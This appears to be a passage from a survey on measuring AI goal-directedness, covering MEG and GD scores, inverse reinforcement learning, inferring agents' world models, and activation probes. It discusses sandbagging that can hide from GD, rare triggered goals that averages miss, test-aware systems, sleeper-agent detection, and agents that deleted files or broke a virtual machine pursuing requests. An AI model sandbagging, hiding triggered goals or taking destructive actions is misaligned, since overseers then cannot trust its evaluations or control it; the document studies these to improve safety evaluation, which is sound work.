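A clumsy system that does its best can have the same MEG as a skilled one that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual − random) / (attainable − random),

where "actual" is the system's average performance, "random" is the average performance of random actions, and "attainable" is the best average performance possible with the system's abilities. A GD of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A GD above 1 means that the analyst has underestimated the abilities.

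For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 13 cm. The model's towers average 16 cm, but they would average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill. Its goal-directedness (GD) is (16 − 13) / (17 − 13) = 0.75. A perfect builder might average 18 cm, but the calculation doesn't use that figure.

Attainable performance is the hard part to estimate. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the model on each separately. They then simulated how it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in those tests. In the tower task, the model can measure blocks any number of times, but each measurement contains a random error. The subtask was to estimate the height of a single block. The simulation took the true heights, added errors like those the model had made in the subtask, and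 chose the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights.

In a second task, the model received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to stack the blocks, while the environment sometimes changed the model's moves or inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. The last task combined measuring, planning and stacking.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of a GD of 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, though the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements,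 and then built a poor tower without taking them.

Conversation length doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Lack of effort is one other possible explanation. Another is that developers trained the models to keep their output short. GD measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a model that balances that goal against brevity will look less goal-directed.

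GD also differed from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at stacking blocks when it had no other task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan, so its GD was lower. The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least in this simple blocks environment.

These findings cover models from early 2025, and the test was already nearly too easy for the best of them. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, and above 70% even for GPT-4. Testing whether newer models are more goal-directed would require harder tasks. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's responses.

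Everitt and colleagues found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but didn't close the gap, and that telling it the answer didn't matter made them worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested ten such prompts on five older models, including GPT-4o, in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. Calling the task meaningless or futile reduced effort and quality in all five, as judged by another language model, while encouragement, rewards and threats had mixed effects. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with overall performance at about 0.33. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between the tasks, which ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion.

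*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves in a grid world with optimal ones. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies how agents move away from an assigned goal over time. A short task with five blocks can't reveal this drift.

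### Objections to behavioural measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples involve goals that the system can't affect. If a grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. Other examples are a stone, which can't move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Neither can change its outcome.

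MEG already handles these cases. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy chooses uniformly at random, so the best predictor does no better than chance and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case, but they think the black hole case depends on how the analyst models the mouse's choices. The score there is also 0 if the mouse's moves don't affect the utility, even if the model treats them as real choices.

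They also point out that the highest possible MEG score in a grid without cheese is 0, so all mice there count as equally goal-directed towards cheese. This is not a problem if MEG is read as an amount of evidence, since such a grid can't provide any. The ratio used by Everitt and colleagues is undefined in these cases because attainable and random performance are equal, which makes the denominator zero.

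Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or any food, and it might want to eat now or later. If the same moves are best for all these goals, the goals get the same MEG. An analyst could put bread at the other end of the grid to separate "cheese" from "food", but only after thinking of that distinction. There is always a finer distinction to test, so behaviour alone may never be enough to identify a single goal.

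The definitions also don't work for several agents that respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other makes decisions, which creates a loop, and MEG requires a causal model without loops. An analyst can treat the second mouse as part of the environment, but only while its way of choosing stays fixed. Game theory can model both mice, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a gap for AI agents that work in teams or negotiate with each other.

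Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency in general. They argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which variables count as causes, which goals count as meaningful and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

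Safety work doesn't need to settle this question. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone knows which frame they use. Two analysts who agree on the goal, the outcomes and the test conditions should get the same MEG for the same system, apart from errors in the search, but a score reported without those choices is close to meaningless. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions.

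### What a score adds to a safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that an office agent doesn't try to gain access to systems it doesn't need. An analyst can write a utility function that rewards extra access and calculate the agent's MEG over many tasks. If the score is clearly above 0 and the agent gains access more often than it would by chance, this is evidence against the claim. The result might only reflect that some tasks require access, so the analyst should use tasks where extra access doesn't help.

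A score near 0 is much weaker support for the claim. It applies to one goal under one set of conditions, and because it is an average, it can hide a goal that the agent rarely pursues. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives it extra access. It picks at random in 999 of every 1,000 choices, but in the remaining one a trigger is present and it always takes the access. Overall, it takes the access 50.05% of the time, which gives a MEG of about 0.0000005 nats per choice. The analyst would need millions of choices to distinguish this from 0.

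A utility function that rewards access only when the trigger is present would raise the score more than a thousandfold, but the analyst would have to include the trigger among the variables. A similar problem arises when a system can recognise that it is being tested.

GD is more useful for checking other evidence. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it failed a test of a dangerous ability. If the model has a GD of 0.75 on similar tasks, it may have failed because it did not fully use its abilities, and the test may understate what it can do. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low GD could also indicate sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But this works only if the model performs to its full ability on the subtasks. If the model in the tower example also sandbagged when measuring single blocks, its attainable height might appear to be 16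 cm instead of 17 cm. Its GD would then be 1, so the measure would not reveal the sandbagging.

A high score isn't reassuring either, even when the goal is the one the user gave. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 computer tasks in which simply carrying out the request was a mistake. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted all the files. In another, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, which was impossible. Some agents kept trying riskier commands until the virtual machine would no longer start.

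On average, the models set out to pursue the goal regardless in 80.8% of tasks, and fully carried out the harmful or mistaken action in 41.3%. The smaller models did less damage mainly because they were less able to finish the tasks. Shayegani and colleagues designed and refined the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But a measure based only on progress towards the user's stated goal would have counted many of these failures as successes.

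## Predicting untested behaviour from inferred goals and beliefs

A goal model fitted to observed behaviour helps a safety argument only if it predicts what the system will do in untested conditions. Usually several goal models fit the observations equally well but make different predictions there. An analyst can eliminate some of them by choosing the test environments carefully. It is harder to tell from behaviour whether a system has an unexpected goal or just plans badly, or what it believes about situations it has never met.

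### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst watches an agent in a known environment and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to each step) under which the agent's behaviour would be the best available. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

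Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions. Behaviour is optimal if no change of action in any state would raise the total discounted reward. For each state and alternative action, this condition is a linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities because it makes every action equally good.

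Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function, called potential shaping, that never changes which behaviour is best. The analyst picks any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′.

For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and receives a reward of 10 for entering the office, where its task ends. It can reach the office through the kitchen or along a corridor, and γ is 0.9. If the kitchen has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, the potentials add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the robot's reward when it enters the kitchen and subtract 5 when it leaves. They also subtract 0.5 for each step it waits there.

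| Route from the hall | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, then office | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Kitchen, then office | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9 |
| Kitchen, and stay there forever | 0 | 4.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0 |

The shaped rewards never give the robot a reason to behave differently, even though they seem to describe one that likes kitchens. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the added terms cancel along any endless path except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. A robot that started in the kitchen would get 5 less on every route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore compares the potential to credit assigned to a state. The cancellation doesn't depend on how the environment works, so an analyst couldn't distinguish the two reward functions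 by experimenting on an optimal agent, and one who only wants to predict its actions can use either. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour in every environment, apart from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them.

Other changes to the reward don't affect behaviour in the observed environment but can affect it elsewhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. If a step can't happen in the observed environment, its reward could be anything. If an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour constrains only their average reward.

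Suppose an agent turns down a gamble with two equally likely outcomes and takes a sure reward of 6. The outcomes might be worth 10 and 0 to it, or 5 and 5, since both average 5. If the chance of the first outcome rises to 90%, the agent should accept the gamble under the first reward function, where it is now worth 9, but still refuse it under the second, where it is still worth 5.

### Choosing the environments

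In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer gains by choosing the environments. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or also value another square y a little less and pass through y when that adds no steps. A maze in which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 separates these explanations, because an agent that values y enough will go there instead. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent can't have both, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

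An observer who could build any environment at all would need surprisingly few of them:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, which state to stay in. Repeating this with the winners finds the state it values most, and repeating it with the losers finds the state it values least.
2. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
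3. Adjust the odds of each gamble, halving the remaining range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. The odds then give the value of the state on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single environment can contain all the pairs or all the gambles, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough. The method assumes that the observer sees what the agent would do in every state, that the agent acts optimally, and that it isn't indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh attach rewards only to the state the agent reaches, so shaping doesn't arise and only the scale and the zero point of the rewards remain undetermined.

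Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square gave the agent a reward of 10, five gave a reward of 1, and the rest gave none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.97 when the mazes were built randomly, and 0.27 when the observer picked each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

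A few well-chosen environments can be more informative than many random ones, which is encouraging for black-box analysis. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related approach in which software looks for an edge case where a hand-written reward function fails, so that its designer can revise it.

### Bad planning or an unexpected goal

A chess program that has lost every game so far may want to win and be very bad at chess, or it may want to lose and be good at losing. The methods above would infer that it wants to lose, because they assume that the agent is optimal.

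Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. Behaviour π fits the pair if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the analyst can always suppose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. This ambiguity, unlike the one in the maze, may remain even when the analyst watches the agent in more environments.

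One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
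- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations adds little to a description of the behaviour, which every complete explanation must contain. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. So if "wants to win and plans badly" fits the behaviour, an explanation with the opposite goal fits it too and is about as simple.

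The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify a person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

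An analyst who only needs to predict the agent's actions can ignore the reversed explanation as long as the agent's planner stays the same, because both explanations then give the same predictions. The predictions differ if the planner changes. If a developer gives the losing chess program more time per move, it should lose less often if its goal is to win, and keep losing if its goal is to lose. AI developers often make similar changes by adding training, tools or computing power. A model that looks harmless because it fails at dangerous tasks could then become dangerous or stay harmless, depending on why it fails.

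Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs assumptions about goals or planning that observation can't supply. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. Measures of goal-directedness also rely on such assumptions, for example that a system acts as randomly as its level of success allows. It is unclear whether assumptions that work for people also work for AI systems, because an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones.

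### Two world models that fit the same data

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent understands its environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, turned the problem round. They supposed that the analyst knows what the agent values and asked what its behaviour reveals about its beliefs. Their basic result needs four assumptions:

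- The agent behaves as if it had a causal world model, which represents how each variable in its environment depends on others.
- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The analyst sees the agent's inputs, actions and utility, and has data on the results of every available action.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the analyst observed it.

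Even these generous assumptions don't settle what the agent will do in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and recovery. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

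Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. The table gives two world models, M and N, that the AI might have. Each cell shows two outcomes in order: whether the patient would recover if given treatment 0, and whether they would recover if given treatment 1 instead.

| Kind of patient | Normal blood pressure | Without the drug (M and N) | Pressure fixed at 1 (M) | Pressure fixed at 1 (N) |
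|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without the drug, M and N agree about every patient, and an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model M would still prefer treatment 1, since it expects a recovery rate of 0.2 under treatment 0 and 0.8 under treatment 1. An AI with model N would switch to treatment 0, since it expects 0.8 under treatment 0 and 0.4 under treatment 1. The models agree about kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1, but differ about kinds 2, 3 and 5, for whom the original data contain no case with a blood pressure of 1. More data from the same hospital wouldn't help distinguish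 the models, because both already predict that data perfectly.

### When observations rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the analyst can rule out at least one action under every world model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if the analyst can rule out all actions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for a safety argument if the dangerous action is one the analyst can rule out.

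Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for changes that fix some variables at known values z. Let c be the information the agent has when it acts, and let utility lie between 0 and 1. For each action d, the analyst takes three numbers from the original environment:

- a(d), the probability of seeing both c and z when the agent takes action d
- b(d), the probability that the variables don't have the values z when the agent takes action d
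- m(d), the average utility in the cases with both c and z

The expected utility of d in the new situation must then lie between a worst case and a best case:

low(d) = m(d)·a(d) / (a(d) + b(d)),

high(d) = (m(d)·a(d) + b(d)) / (a(d) + b(d)).

The analyst can rule out an action d* if and only if low(d) > high(d*) for some other action d. The worst case for d is then better than the best case for d*, so the agent would not choose d* under any world model that fits the data.

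In the medical example, the AI has no other information about the patient, so the denominators equal 1. In the worst case, treatment 1 works only for the patients who had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered under treatment 1, which gives 0.4. In the best case, treatment 0 works for the 0.2 of patients who had a blood pressure of 1 and recovered under treatment 0, and for all of the 0.6 whose blood pressure was 0, which gives 0.8. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the analyst can't rule out treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best case for treatment 1 is 1, a difference of −0.8, so the analyst can't rule out treatment 1 either.

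Now suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already have a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 works for 70 of these 90, and treatment 0 works for 30. Even if treatment 1 failed for all of the other 10 patients and treatment 0 worked for all of them, treatment 1 would still work for more patients overall, 70 compared with 40. The analyst can then be sure that a grounded AI won't choose treatment 0.

When the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, as here, the gap between the treatments among patients with the fixed value must be larger than the share of patients without it. This is impossible if at most half of the original cases have the fixed value. The analyst's ability to predict the AI therefore depends heavily on how familiar the new situation is, and a large, well-recorded data set doesn't make up for unfamiliarity.

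Evidence from several environments can tighten the bounds. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the analyst can never rule out any action. Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the two differences in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI is pursuing a proxy for recovery, the observations are useless for predicting its untested behaviour unless the analyst knows how closely the proxy is related to recovery.

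The bounds are worst cases over all the world models that fit the observed behaviour, including strange ones. An AI trained on medical literature might be much more likely to have model M than model N. An analyst with evidence for that can make a stronger prediction, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

### Recovering a world model from the policy alone

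Three of the same researchers also have a much more positive result. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an analyst can recover a world model from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, without looking inside the agent. The analyst must be able to give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses. The proof also assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe the current state, and that every state can be reached from every other.

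Suppose the analyst wants to know the probability p that pressing a button in a certain room opens a hatch. The procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals:

1. Ask the agent to return to the room and press the button n times. It succeeds if it achieves either of two results: the hatch opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of them.
2. Start with r = 0, where "more than r" is usually the better bet, and repeat the question with larger values of r.
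3. Note the value of r at which the agent switches to "at most r". A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is about p(n + 1).
4. Divide that value by n + 1 to estimate p.

With n = 99 and p = 0.3, a perfect agent switches at r = 30, which gives an estimate of 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of how the environment responds to actions.

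Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ, which means that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For goals with up to n steps, where n is greater than 1, the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals reduce this bound, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events, which may be the ones a safety analyst cares about most. With the same n and δ and a true probability of 0.001, the error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

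The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state next, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, although the environment was tiny compared with any that a language model operates in.

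The two results don't conflict. The procedure recovers the probability of each outcome after each action, and in the medical example M and N agree on those probabilities. They differ on what would happen if someone held the patient's blood pressure fixed, which the procedure doesn't test. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

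The procedure also normally recovers how the environment works, not what the agent believes about it. To recover the agent's beliefs, the analyst must assume that it acts almost as well as it can according to its own world model. An agent that recognised the questions as a test and answered strategically would violate that assumption.

### Experiments that separate rival explanations

An analyst who can change the environment can learn more than bounds. In the maze experiment where one agent followed the floor and another followed the pill, moving the pill distinguished the two explanations. This was one of six small experiments in which Déletang and colleagues treated every agent as a black box. Three of the others also compared a pair of agents that behaved alike until the experimenters changed something.

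| Question | Before the change | Change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent remember a cue? | Right end of the maze: 0.996 and 0.990 | Push it to the opposite wall | 0.996 and 0.107 |
| Can it find a reward anywhere in a room? | Finds the reward: 0.988 and 0.965 | Move the reward to the north | 0.985 and 0.230 |
| Does it fetch a key only when it needs one? | Takes the key with the door closed: 0.998 and 0.998 | Open the door | 0.513 and 0.996 |

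In the memory experiment, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor showed which end of the maze held the reward. The second agent had no internal memory. It walked along one wall or the other and used its own position as a reminder, so pushing it to the other wall sent it to the wrong end. In the reward experiment, the second agent had trained only with rewards in the southern part of the room. It found 71% of rewards in the west and 51% in the east, but only 23% in the north.

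The fifth experiment had two agents that stepped left or right together, one leading and the other copying. Watching them gave no evidence about which was the leader. The experimenters then forced the red agent to step left. The probability that the blue agent was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.82 if blue stepped right, and fell to 0.36 if blue also stepped left.

In the last experiment, the researchers saw an agent take a red pill in a room with one gate open, and asked what it would have done if the gate to an identical room had been open instead. They calculated a 99% probability that it would have taken the red pill there too. This confidence depended on assuming that the agent was one of two known types, one trained to collect red pills and the other to collect green ones. Déletang and colleagues say that an analyst can't make meaningful claims of this kind without a suitable population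 of similar agents.

These experiments used simple grids, and the researchers had often trained the agents to differ in a known way. The results therefore show that the method works once someone has the right hypotheses. Even then, more than one explanation may fit the results. The agent that always fetches the key might want keys, or it might treat every door as closed because it had trained only with closed doors. Testing it in a room with a key but no door would help to distinguish these explanations.

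### What internal evidence could add

When several models fit a system's behaviour, looking inside the system can provide evidence about which one it uses. With the medical AI, an analyst might look for an internal estimate of recovery when the input shows that a drug has fixed the patient's blood pressure. An estimate of 0.8 for treatment 0 would favour model N over model M before the AI had treated anyone in the new group. With the agent that always fetches the key, the analyst could check whether its activations distinguish open doors from closed ones. If they don't, the agent probably can't be using the door's state. A difference in activations would be harder to interpret, because the network may encode the state of a visible door without using that information.

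Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is computed from its activations, so the activations must contain any world model that can be recovered from the policy. Reading the activations could also reveal knowledge that does not show in the policy, for example in an agent that understands its environment but plans badly. But methods for reading activations usually depend on labels or concepts that the analyst supplies, which can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the analyst's decoder. Richens and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it needs only the agent's choices.

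Internal evidence could also help identify goals, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only inference from behaviour. A network might contain one part that scores outcomes and another that searches for actions with high scores. Finding these parts would count against the explanation that the system has the opposite goal and chooses the worst actions for it. But the analyst would still need a reason to treat the scores as the system's goal, and to expect the same parts to control its actions in the new conditions.

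## Reading beliefs, goals and plans from a network's activations

An analyst can use a goal model to decide what to look for inside a system. If an agent crosses a grid because it wants to reach a certain square, it probably represents that square's position, its own position, what lies between them and its next moves. The analyst can try to read each of these from the activations. When the agent takes a wrong turn, the analyst may also be able to tell from these readings whether it misjudged the layout or was heading for something else.

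### Training and checking a probe

The usual tool is a probe. For a yes-or-no property, the simplest kind computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is the activation vector, and answers yes if the score is above 0. The analyst records activations on inputs for which the answer is known, adjusts w and b until the probe makes few mistakes, and then measures its accuracy on new inputs. This is a linear probe. A non-linear probe has a layer or more of its own units and can pick up more complicated patterns.

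High accuracy means that someone can work out the property from the activations. The network may not have worked it out, because a powerful probe can do much of the work itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this. Suppose the real task is to read each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

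selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% is poor evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the control result and using the simplest probe that works.

Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares to a well-known 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Random weights scramble the input but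 don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a probe may still be able to recover that information.

Even a real representation may be one that the network never uses. An analyst can test for this by removing the part of the activation that the probe relies on:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If w is (2, 0) and h is (5, 2), removing the component of h along w leaves h′ = (0, 2). After this removal, the probe gives the same output for every input. If the network then does worse at its task, it probably used the information, though the removal may have damaged something else too. If its performance doesn't change, the network may still use another copy of the information.

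An alarm doesn't need this extra evidence. The probe that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents could be built from just two versions of a short exchange, one in which the assistant answered yes when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and one in which it answered no. The difference between the activations for the two versions was enough to pick out prompts containing the trigger, although the exchange contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The alarm can work whether or not the model used that difference, but a claim about what the model wants depends heavily on whether it did.

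### A language model walks to a goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tests an agent's behaviour and also looks for its map and plan in its activations. The agent was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt showed it a whole grid as text, with one symbol per square: A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. The agent had to choose one move at a time and take the shortest route to G. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

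About 87% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 67% of its moves in the densest mazes were right. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first and reached the goal.

The model also went for keys it didn't need. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in these grids were wrong, but 75% of the wrong moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. They also report that the key reduced its success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but a difference of about four runs in a hundred could easily be chance.

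Behaviour alone doesn't show whether getting the key was one of the model's goals or the model mistakenly predicted that it would need the key, as with the earlier maze agent that always fetched a key. The internal readings came from grids without keys, so they don't answer this either.

### Reading the map

The map probe predicted what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations on the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model started reasoning. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The non-linear probe, which had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, classified about 70% of squares correctly overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe classified 39.1% correctly on those grids.

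The probe's score of 75.7% is less impressive than it sounds. If walls run all the way round the edge, as in the paper's example grids, 40 of the 121 squares are always walls. A fixed map that marks those squares as walls and the rest as open floor would be 98% correct on an open grid without using any activations, though it would do worse in a maze. The probe's score is lower partly because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of each kind of square, so it predicts the agent and the goal too often.

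The probe's accuracy in locating the goal is better evidence. On 15-by-15 grids, its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position. Always guessing the centre would give an average error of more than six steps if the goals were spread evenly. The activations therefore contain the goal's approximate position. They also contain the agent's, but much less information about the walls.

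Arghal and colleagues take the linear probe's failure as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the probe's design could also explain it. Their linear probe adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so moving one square to the right changes the score for "goal" by the same amount on every grid. Such a probe would reproduce maps that differ from grid to grid poorly, even if the model stored each position linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would have been a fairer test.

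The non-linear probe raises the opposite worry, that it computes the map instead of reading it from the activations. The activations might record only that G was the 58th symbol in the grid. A probe that had learned the grid's width could convert that into the third square of the sixth row, even if the model had never represented rows and columns. The paper reports no control with random labels or an untrained network, so its results don't show how much of the map came from the probe.

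### Do the agent's mistakes fit its map?

An agent that makes a wrong move may still be acting correctly on its beliefs about the world. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

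That conclusion follows only if the decoded map explains more mistakes than a wrong map would. Suppose the goal is six squares to the agent's right, in the same row on open floor, and the agent mistakenly moves up. If the probe misplaces the goal by one row, up or down at random, then half the time the goal appears one row higher and moving up looks optimal. The probe's error would then seem to explain half of such mistakes, even though it is unrelated to them.

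An unrelated map would also explain some mistakes. On open floor, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a given move would be optimal on such a map about 45% of the time. Walls lower this figure, but at least one move in four is always optimal. The baseline for the 57.9% is therefore roughly 25% to 45%, but it could be higher for a map that resembles the true grid with random errors. The paper doesn't report what share of errors a shuffled or deliberately wrong map would explain.

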